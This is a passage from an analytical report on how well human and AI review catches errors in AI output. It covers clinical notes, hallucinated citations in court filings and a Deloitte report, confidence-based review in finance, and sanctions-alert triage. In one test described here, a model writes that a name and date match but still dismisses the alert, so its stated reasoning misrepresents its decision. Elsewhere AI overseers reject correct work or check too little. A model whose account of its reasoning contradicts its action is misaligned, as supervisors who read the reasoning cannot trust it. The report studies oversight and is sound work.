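O'Kane and colleagues also write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and they come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The study's 217 notes date from 2016, and no language model drafted them. Doctors dictated each note, Nuance's speech recognition software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared every stage with their own careful transcription of the audio.

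| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, and the transcriptionists accounted for 106 of those. Doctors then roughly halved the errors that remained. A clinic that uses an ambient scribe typically has only the doctor's check, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to what that check will achieve. Doctors might catch a larger share of the errors in unedited text, since those errors are more frequent and often more obvious, but the study can't show that.

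Some doctors do not seem to have read the notes closely. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. These omissions were visible on the page, unlike those in a fluent AI draft. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, by which time doctors may have forgotten details of what they had dictated.

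When doctors dictated notes, they chose what to include, and the software only had to transcribe their words correctly. An ambient scribe also selects the content, so doctors have to check what it included and left out as well as the wording.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals test for shared blind spots before they introduce a model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference answer fixed in advance. Each case then falls into one of four groups. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases:

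| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model could help the clinician correct her errors in the 80 cases where only she is wrong, but it could mislead her in the 60 where only it is wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The actual number is 15, about twice what chance would produce.

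Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen either answer. In the example, there are 140. If the second clinician decides 90% of them correctly, 14 errors remain, plus the 15 that nobody noticed because both were wrong in the same case, for a total of 29. (This treats every shared error as an agreement, and 90% may be optimistic, since disagreements are likely to be the harder cases.)

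Now suppose another model also makes 75 errors but shares 50 of them with the clinician. They would disagree only 70 times, and about 7 of those disagreements would be decided wrongly. Adding the 50 shared errors, which cause no disagreement, about 57 errors would remain. The two models are equally accurate, but the second leaves almost twice as many errors.

Testing whether a model shares too many errors with a clinician is difficult because it requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few clinics could establish the correct answer for that many cases. A looser threshold would require fewer cases but would let through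 models that share more errors with clinicians.

The overlap in errors can also change when people and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. In another trial, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Measuring the four groups separately could therefore give reassuring results even if their errors become more alike in practice.

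Amoei and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and have not tested it in an interactive workflow. To their knowledge, no hospital has published the four-way count for its own cases. They recommend a second round in which clinicians use the model, because the first round can measure only how many errors the model could help correct.

A clinic could have some doctors answer a sample of portal messages before seeing the AI drafts, then check their replies and the drafts against a list of what each reply must contain, so that omissions count as errors. Other doctors would then edit the drafts for the same messages. The clinic could count how many of the model's errors these doctors corrected, and how many appeared in their edited replies but not in the replies written without a draft.

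## Court filings and consulting reports that passed review with AI errors

Law firms and consultancies have missed AI errors in documents that their own staff were supposed to check, much as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed errors that researchers had planted. Courts and clients made some of these firms explain how the errors got through, so more is known about their failed checks than companies usually reveal. Most of the errors are in references, which outsiders can look up.

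### A false title on a real article

In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over song lyrics. In spring 2025, the two sides disagreed about how many records of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample. In a written declaration, Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, proposed a 25% margin of error. The publishers wanted 5%, which would have required about 25 times as many records.

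A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, found an article to support Chen through a Google search. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025) says she gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The footnote credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", as reproduced in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The linked article is by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, and its title begins "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events". Claude's formatting also gave another source the wrong title and added a word to the name of a third source's author.

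Latham's staff checked the citations by hand. They clicked the link, read the article, judged that it supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice that the title and authors in the footnote didn't match the article's. They seem to have assumed that the footnote named the article they were reading.

The publishers' lawyers found the error and raised it at a hearing on 13 May. They also dispute that the article supports Chen, so even the part of the check that Latham considers successful is open to argument. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) points out that the article gives a range of 10% to 50%, whereas Anthropic had called 25% "widely accepted".

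Ten days later, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the matter in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but thought it less serious than it had first appeared, because the article was real and a person had found it. She could not see how a manual check had missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph that relied on the article and counted the error against the whole declaration's credibility.

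Another judge's standing order in the case already required lead trial counsel to certify that they had personally verified the content's accuracy, but nobody had done so. Latham responded to the error with "multiple levels of additional review", but Dukanovic does not say what the additional reviewers compare. If they also click the link and check only whether the article supports the claim, they could miss the same kind of error.

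### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for not meeting their obligations. The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that an academic had found in it. The list appears in Rishniw (2025), *Urgent response requested*, a set of emails and letters between the department and Deloitte.

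Deloitte's report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but the report gave it the wrong title. An academic, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Chris Rudge of Sydney University, said the report also cited Carney's article for a point it did not make. Fortune adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

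Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that Deloitte staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. It said this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, complained that Deloitte had described the errors to her department as poorly transcribed references and never mentioned AI as the cause.

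In both cases, the firm used AI for a task it regarded as clerical. People who think a tool is only tidying punctuation have little reason to check whether it has changed an author's name. But in Deloitte's case, it is less clear that the check itself was too narrow. Deloitte (2025) accepted in an apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The apology doesn't describe those processes, so it is unknown whether a reviewer who followed them would have looked up Crawford's books.

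Deloitte had completed a review under its chief risk officer by 26 September, before it sent the apology. In its reply to Rishniw that day, it reported that it had corrected the references, revised the summary of the court case and left its findings and recommendations unchanged. It had also added a note about AI, which it described as covering the code analysis that the department had approved. In the letter, it didn't mention a note about the citations or answer Rishniw's question about how it had verified the references.

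The new version may still have contained errors, since another version replaced it in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee. CFO Dive reported a refund of just over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

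### Two failed safeguards at Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

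In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) said that two safeguards had failed. The firm requires lawyers who use AI to check its output independently, but they had not followed this policy. Its general review of legal citations also missed the AI errors, along with others that seemed to come at least partly from manual mistakes.

The firm's rules on AI were already strict. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use the tools, and the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every case citation for substantive and non-substantive accuracy. Anyone who had followed it would have found that one of the cases did not exist, so a stricter rule would probably have made little difference.

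An attached schedule of corrections suggests that the citation review was weak even without AI. It has 21 entries for the motion, including wrong volume numbers, page numbers and quotations, and another 21 for five other filings, which the firm believes contain no AI errors. Most of the mistakes in those five filings are small, such as a wrong paragraph number. But one entry corrects the subtitles of two reports, from a United Nations office and Amnesty International, and Claude made a similar mistake with a title in the *Concord* case.

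A weak citation review may go unnoticed as long as the lawyer catches most errors first. Suppose an AI tool introduces 100 errors, the lawyer who used it finds 90, and the citation review finds half of the remaining 10, so five stay in the filing. If the lawyer doesn't check, the citation review still finds half, but 50 errors stay in the filing.

The firm re-reviewed its other filings in the case and submitted a corrected motion. It was still considering whether to change its training and review.

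### What a reference check has to compare

A reference can be wrong in several ways, and each requires a different comparison.

| What should be true | How a reviewer can check it | An error that got through |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Search for it in a library catalogue or legal database | Crawford's books in Deloitte's report |
| The title and authors are right | Compare them with the source's first page | The statistics article in *Concord* |
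| The volume, year and page are right | Compare them with the source | Several cases in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion |
| The quotation is exact | Find the words in the source | The Bankruptcy Code in the same motion |
| The source supports the claim | Read the relevant passage | Carney's article, according to the academic |

A formatting check confirms only that a reference has all its parts in the right order, without making any of these comparisons. False references from a language model usually pass it.

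Such a check made more sense when people wrote references themselves. Someone who copies a title from an article normally has the article open, so the source exists and the most likely mistakes are slips such as swapped digits in a page number. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably concentrate on numbers and quotations. But a language model can write a plausible title without having seen the source, so different errors become likely. Latham's reviewers corrected the numbers and missed the title, as one would expect from people looking for human mistakes.

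A check can also come too early. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes how Quinn Patton, a small Maryland law firm, researched its cases in the legal database Westlaw and then had an AI tool edit the briefs. The firm's lawyers said the tool introduced errors, and a judge found inaccurate quotations in several briefs. Research done before an edit can't catch errors the edit introduces, so someone has to compare the quotations with the cases after the last edit.

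In August 2026, outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted citing nonexistent cases in a dispute over a house fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (2026), the lawyer responsible had used a legal AI product called Irys and had not checked the citations. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, adds that the lawyer mistakenly believed the product was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. Her mistake resembles *automation bias*, except that the check she relied on had never taken place.

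### What the known cases leave out

Outsiders found the errors in *Concord*, the Deloitte report, the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and the State Farm filings. These cases don't show that internal review never works, because when a firm's own reviewer catches a false citation, the firm corrects it and nobody else hears about it.

*A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) reports 1,870 court cases in the AI Hallucination Cases Database as of 11 August 2026. There is no matching count of AI-assisted filings that reviewers checked successfully, so the total can't be turned into an error rate or a detection rate. Suppose 100 filings contain a false citation, the firms' reviewers catch 90, and opponents notice 5 of the 10 that reach a court. The database would gain five cases, the same number as if only 10 filings had contained a false citation, reviewers had caught none, and opponents had noticed 5.

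Errors that nobody noticed are missing too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) adds that courts notice some false citations without mentioning them, and that many decisions never reach the database its author searches. Opposing lawyers also catch errors unevenly, because they have the most reason to look up the cases they want to dispute. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which opposing counsel missed two nonexistent cases that a lawyer had cited for a legal standard nobody contested.

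It is therefore hard to tell whether the problem is growing. According to Sugar, a federal appeals court wrote in June 2026 that it "shows no sign of abating". But Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks these cases, has found fewer this year. He attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models. That seems plausible, but some errors may also have become harder to notice. Sugar warns that current tools often misquote real cases, which is less obvious than inventing one.

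The causes are also uncertain. The fullest accounts come from the firms at fault, which have an interest in presenting an error as an honest mistake. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* denied using AI and said he had copied the citations from another brief, which could not be found.

### Another signature or a different check

Most of these organisations added a layer of review or repeated an existing rule. Latham added reviewers, while Deloitte reviewed one report and made a limited disclosure. KPMG withdrew a report in 2026 after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, concluded that only 5 of its 45 citations correctly pointed to their source. According to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, KPMG said it expects staff to follow its guidelines, which already include human oversight to validate content. Disclosure may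 prompt a client to read more carefully, but someone still has to look up the references to find the false ones.

Quinn Patton stopped using the AI tool to edit documents that contain case citations. This removes one source of errors but doesn't make the firm's check any better at finding errors from other sources.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, has gone further than most by specifying what people must verify. Henderson reports that lawyers and people who represent themselves will have to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document or impose a fine for noncompliance. The rule could well have helped in the State Farm case, where nobody had looked up the citations. It might have done little in *Concord*, because Latham's lawyers had checked their citations by hand and could have signed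 in good faith.

A signature is also weak evidence that a brief was checked if the person signing had no time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief, which contained false authorities, at the last minute. He took responsibility for the errors, and the judge fined only his two colleagues. Responsibility gives lawyers a reason to check future briefs, but it did not prevent the errors in this case.

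A more useful instruction would be to find each source independently, copy its title and authors from the first page, and compare them with the reference. This small form of *re-performance* would have exposed both the false title in *Concord* and the invented books in Deloitte's report. Software could do some of this checking. The Daily Record describes CiteSentinel, which flags case law and statutes that might not exist, but the tool would probably have missed the error in *Concord*, where the source was a journal article and the link worked. Before relying on such a tool, a firm could test it with *seeded errors*, including both nonexistent sources and real sources with false titles.

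## Document checks in regulated finance

A law firm can look up every reference in a brief, but a fund administrator that uses a language model to extract thousands of fees, dates and names from documents may not have enough staff to check each one. It would like people to review only the answers that are likely to be wrong. The simplest way to select them is to have the model output its confidence in every answer and to send people those below some threshold. Nobody reads the answers above the threshold before they take effect, so *h*, the share of unflagged errors that a person still finds, is zero for those answers. The administrator is therefore relying on the model's confidence to be low when its answers are wrong.

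### Passing a demonstration and passing a production test

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested how well this works on six tasks from financial firms. The models extracted fields from a fund's terms, screened names against a reference list, checked whether a balance agreed with its transactions, classified clients under EU investment rules, summarised long filings, and compared fees across several filings. Four models did each task in three setups:

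- In the plain setup, the model only did the task.
- In the cited setup, it also quoted a source passage and stated a confidence for each answer, and declined to answer if the document gave no basis for one.
- In the self-checked setup, it then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

This makes 72 combinations of task, model and setup. Ahuja ran each three times and scored 5,093 elements, such as a single extracted field.

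The model passed a demonstration in 57 combinations, meaning it got everything right on one case in one run. Only 32 combinations passed a stricter production test, which required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, the same answer each time, and quotations that occur in the source at least 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence also had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja measures this as the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. Chance would give 0.5, and the pass mark is 0.70.

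Of the 25 combinations that passed only the demonstration, 22 failed for the familiar reason that they were not accurate enough. The other three failed only because their answers changed between runs. A firm that tests such a tool once can't assume it will make the same errors next month.

A weak tool can also pass a demonstration by luck. One model correctly judged whether a balance agreed with its transactions only about half the time, no better than guessing, and it gave the correct discrepancy even less often. Its accuracy was 32% on this task and 93% across all six tasks. A manager who saw it answer one yes-or-no question had about an even chance of seeing a correct answer.

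### Setting the threshold on half the cases

To estimate how much people would have to review, Ahuja set a confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Suppose a firm knows the correct entries for 400 invoices. It takes 200 of them, on which the model made 10 errors, and ranks the model's entries by confidence. If the firm tolerates errors in 1% of entries, it can leave two uncorrected. Entries with a confidence of at least 90 include only two errors, so the firm sets the threshold at 90 and would have people review entries below that.

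The firm then applies the same threshold to the other 200 entries. If three of them are wrong but have a confidence of at least 90, 1.5% of the 200 are wrong and unreviewed, and the threshold has failed. The firm would have missed this failure if it had chosen the threshold after seeing the errors in all 400 entries, which it cannot do with next month's invoices.

| | Plain | Cited | Self-checked |
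|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | none stated | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Share people must review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Share if the firm knew the errors in advance | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| Combinations that stayed within the 1% tolerance | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average seconds per run | 9.7 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

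Ahuja concludes that asking for citations and confidence safely halves the review, and that self-checking is the only setup that exceeds the error tolerance. The second claim is too strong. The cited setup also exceeded the tolerance in three of 20 combinations, and self-checking did so in only one more, a difference that could easily be chance. The plain setup could not fail, because people reviewed everything.

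The 44% for self-checking is also lower than the 47% a firm would need to review with perfect hindsight. The two figures cover different sets of cases, but part of the apparent saving probably came from reviewing too little.

The 100% for the plain setup follows largely from how Ahuja defined the measure, because without a stated confidence the method cannot choose which answers to skip. But the plain tools extracted every field correctly, and a firm that had confirmed this on enough documents might reasonably stop reviewing extraction. Some of the saving in the other setups may also come from tasks with almost no errors to find, since the average confidence scores of 0.629 and 0.653 fall below Ahuja's pass mark. For summaries the score was 0.520, so using confidence to choose which claims to review would be hardly better than choosing at random.

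These figures also assume that people catch every error they review. Suppose the cited setup produces 1,000 answers, 52 of them wrong, and the threshold leaves 10 errors in the unread half. If the reviewer finds 80% of the other 42, she misses about 8, so about 18 errors remain in total. If she read all 1,000 answers and found 80% of the errors, about 10 would remain. To match that by reading half, she would have to find all 42. She would have twice as long for each answer, and errors would be more common in what she read, which tends to help people find them. The test included no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether that would be enough.

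Ahuja, an independent researcher working alone, chose the pass marks from professional experience. The documents for four of the six tasks were synthetic, and the tools would probably do worse on real ones, which have scanning faults and inconsistent wording. One answer key was also wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja noticed only because the result seemed implausible. A firm that sets its threshold using answers from its own staff could make the same mistake, and would then trust the model most where it makes the same errors as the staff.

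A second model can also determine what people review. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a trial in which one model decides whether two entries on different watchlists refer to the same person or organisation, and another looks for reasons to doubt the decision. If they disagree, a person reviews the pair. This avoids relying on a model's stated confidence, but if both models make the same mistake, no person reviews the pair.

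### When checking costs more than it saves

A threshold shows which answers are most likely to be wrong, but a firm also has to decide whether reviewing them is worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a model drafts a short brief with nine figures from company filings. A reviewer can look up the source of each figure in 3 minutes, so checking the whole brief takes 27 minutes. An error that reaches the client takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to correct.

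If a share *q* of briefs contain an error, skipping the check loses an average of 600*q* minutes per brief. A full check takes 27 minutes per brief and, in this example, finds every error. The two times are equal when *q* = 27/600 = 4.5%. Below that error rate, a full check takes more time than it saves.

The break-even rate depends on how long an error takes to fix. If a wrong figure takes one hour to fix, a full check saves time only when more than 45% of briefs contain an error. If it takes 100 hours, the break-even rate is 0.45%. With a single threshold for all documents, people would therefore check trivial figures too often or serious ones too rarely.

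Lijo tested partial checks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model reviewed 25 briefs at each lookup limit, and each brief contained one seeded error. The table combines its detection rates with the costs above but excludes the time to correct an error.

| Lookups | Seeded errors caught | Minutes per brief if 2% contain an error | If 5% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 30 | 60 |
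| 1 | 32% | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 48% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 100% | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The first lookup is worth the most because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict. On these figures, one lookup is the cheapest choice when 1.6% to 5.9% of briefs contain an error. But with 25 briefs, the true detection rate for one lookup could be roughly 17% to 52%, so the 1.6% and 5.9% limits are very approximate.

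In a separate experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how many figures to check. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three out of four briefs. At 10% or higher, it checked all nine. Its instructions gave the costs, and it often wrote out the comparison, so it was mostly following the arithmetic it had been given.

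The reviewer did much worse when Lijo told it that 3% of briefs contained an error, although the true rate was 30%. It then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Checking less saved 21 minutes per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to escaped errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that revealed an error, it corrected the error, so all the harm came from checking too little.

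These results are not direct evidence about people, who may get tired, skim, or ignore the stated costs. The experiment was also small, covering one reviewing model and one kind of document. But a firm can make the same mistake by estimating the error rate from the errors its reviewers catch.

To estimate the error rate properly, a firm has to fully check a random sample of drafts. If about 67 drafts all turn out correct, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. For a break-even rate of 0.45%, it would need about 670 correct drafts. It would also have to repeat the exercise when the model or the kind of document changes. Lijo's drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so on those costs the firm could have skipped the review, but only for briefs written after those 140 had been checked.

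Lijo also gives a mathematical model of what happens as AI drafts improve. In the model, a reviewer takes an average of κ minutes to find an error if there is one. Missing an error leads to a loss of *c* minutes, and correcting one takes *R* minutes. She keeps looking until another minute of search would save less than a minute. When she stops, the chance that an error remains is κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, that is 0.85%, whether 2% or 30% of the drafts originally contained an error.

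If that is right, a better drafting model saves the reviewer time, but she still misses the same number of errors until the model is good enough for her to stop checking. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, would reduce both the time she spends and the number of errors she misses. Lijo's experiment could not test this properly, because nine lookups found every error. Real reviewers may also keep checking out of habit or stop too early.

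### A record of checking can make an AI overseer more suspicious

A firm that lacks reviewers may have a second model check the first, and may give it a record of how the first model did the work. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, more detailed records led some overseer models to reject correct recommendations more often. The paper calls its 19 requests compliance tasks because each restaurant had to meet a list of criteria, but the requests contain no financial rules, and no people took part in the experiment.

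The most detailed record included a claim to have verified the criterion that the incorrect recommendation violated, but this did not mislead the overseers. Where the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the false-alarm rate across all five models rose from 39% with no record to 60% with the most detailed one, while their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones stayed about the same. Each additional level of detail raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 44%.

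Overseers explained about 60% of their rejections in that condition by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant eliminated this complaint. The remaining false alarms came partly from overseers treating anything the reviews did not confirm as wrong, which some did more often when the record was detailed. A firm can therefore reduce false alarms by labelling its evidence, and may do better to withhold the drafting model's account of its own diligence from the overseer.

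Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed record is worthwhile only if a missed error costs about fifteen times as much as a false alarm, which could well be true of a sanctions breach. But the calculation rests on a fall in missed errors from 1.4% to zero, and such a small fall is hard to estimate from 19 requests.

Reassurance made Lijo's reviewer check less, the opposite of its effect on the restaurant overseers. This may be partly because the reviewer had to use lookups to see the evidence, while the overseers already had all of it. Real financial reviews are probably closer to Lijo's experiment, because someone usually has to open another document to find the error.

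The restaurant experiment gives another reason to distrust stated confidence. The overseer with the most false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. Another model's confidence was about 16 points lower when it was wrong, so a firm would have to test how confidence relates to errors for each model it uses.

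### Dismissing sanctions and money-laundering alerts

Banks already divide their reviews in a similar way. Screening software raises an alert when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, and other software raises alerts for unusual payments. An analyst dismisses each alert or escalates it to an investigator. Most alerts are false. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% are. A model that could dismiss the false alerts would save a lot of work, but if it dismisses an alert about someone who is on a sanctions list, the bank may break the law without finding out.

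To measure how often its model wrongly dismisses alerts, a bank would need people to investigate from scratch a sample of the alerts the model dismissed in live use. No one appears to have published such an evaluation of a language model. The published evidence comes from past cases, constructed tests, and figures about the alerts that analysts saw.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes a system that screens names for TikTok Pay and sends questions to human experts about uncertain cases. It was tested on 11,846 real cases, of which 156 were true matches. With a limit of 50 questions, the system found 80% of the matches. With no limit, it sent 3,121 questions and found 94%, missing about nine people. It also wrongly matched about 1,390 of the other customers, and a match usually prevents someone from opening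 an account.

These rates are calculated as if the human experts were always right. If an expert wrongly dismissed a true match, the system would be marked correct for dismissing it too, and finding it would count as a false alarm. The system also stores the experts' answers and applies them to later cases, so one wrong answer could affect many customers. He and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect feedback could harm the system's performance.

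Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, describe how Bank of America's monitoring system automatically released payments if their alerts matched criteria that an analyst had once cleared as a false positive. A mistaken clearance could therefore become a standing rule that nobody reviewed again. In October 2026, US regulators fined the bank $1.2 billion over this and other failings. The system followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but a model that learns from past dismissals could repeat mistakes in the same way.

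Other reports from live systems mostly cover the cases that analysts saw. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one month's use of a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. A language model explains each alert to three analysts. The share of alerts that analysts judged worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Worthwhile alerts therefore rose from about 129 a month to 269, which suggests that the new system finds more mules. But the analysts read the model's explanation before deciding, so it may have persuaded them that some alerts were worthwhile, and the figures don't show how many mules raised no alert.

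Companies tend to report time savings. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, the consultancy McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40% and produce reports that were more complete when measured against a checklist. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. FIS, whose agent uses Anthropic's Claude models, requires an analyst to confirm every closure. One bank expects the agent to cut first-review time by more than 90%, but it is unknown how many wrong closures an analyst would notice in the remaining time.

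Starling Bank's AI agent decides an anti-money-laundering alert within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* notes that the bank has not disclosed how extensively people review those decisions. In *98% to 1%*, the software firm causaLens claims a 0% false-negative rate for an unnamed client. Such a figure means little without the number of true matches in the test, because a system that misses 10% of matches would still have about a 4% chance of finding every match in a test with 30.

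### What constructed tests add

When researchers invent the customers, they know the right answer for every alert, including the dismissed ones. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictitious customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Three models dismissed or escalated each alert under a written bank policy. Huyut compared the models' decisions with those of a simple rule that dismissed an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

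The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for the rule. With 21 faulty records excluded, the rule missed no listed people, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of the models passed the preregistered test, which allowed them to miss at most 2 percentage points more listed people than the rule. The program that generated the customers had given the 21 listed people in those records the wrong kind of birth date. The rule dismissed them, as the policy required, but the test counted the dismissals as misses, so the models initially seemed to pass.

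The models missed people for different reasons. One treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, although the policy said not to, and another mistook spelling variants for different names. The third usually wrote that the name and date were compatible but still dismissed the alert. A supervisor who read only its reasoning would have seen a correct analysis. Software could catch that contradiction by comparing the stated assessment with the decision. Huyut also suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model to judge only the names, but did not test this.

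Two other studies show how much the result depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with conventional name-matching software on 2,756 pairs of organisation names and addresses. The models raised 92% fewer false alarms and detected 11% more matches. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model on its own did worse than older machine-learning methods at assessing money-laundering alerts. A system that added retrieved evidence and further checks to the model raised far fewer false alarms than fixed rules did, but found slightly fewer of the suspicious alerts (75% against 78%).

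Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the alerts a model dismissed, because a wrong escalation will reach an investigator anyway. Random samples would help estimate how often a model dismisses true matches, which is unknown for current deployments, but the samples need to be large. If a model dismissed 100,000 alerts, 20 of which concerned people who were on the list, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none of the 20, and the bank might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

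Sampling also can't find people who never raised an alert. In Huyut's test, conventional name matching missed 31% of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in a Turkish spelling, a far larger loss than any model caused. Starling had a gap at the same stage until early 2023 because it screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, which contributed to a fine from its regulator. A bank could look for both kinds of error by putting fictitious customers with listed people's details, including unusual spellings of their names, through the whole process and counting how many reach an investigator.

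## Checking food-assistance payments in the United States

American states regularly measure how many of their food-assistance payments were wrong, whereas banks rarely learn which of the alerts they dismissed were real. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps low-income households buy groceries. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). States decide who is eligible and how much each household gets, based on details such as household size, income and expenses. Every month, they recalculate the payments for a random sample of these households.

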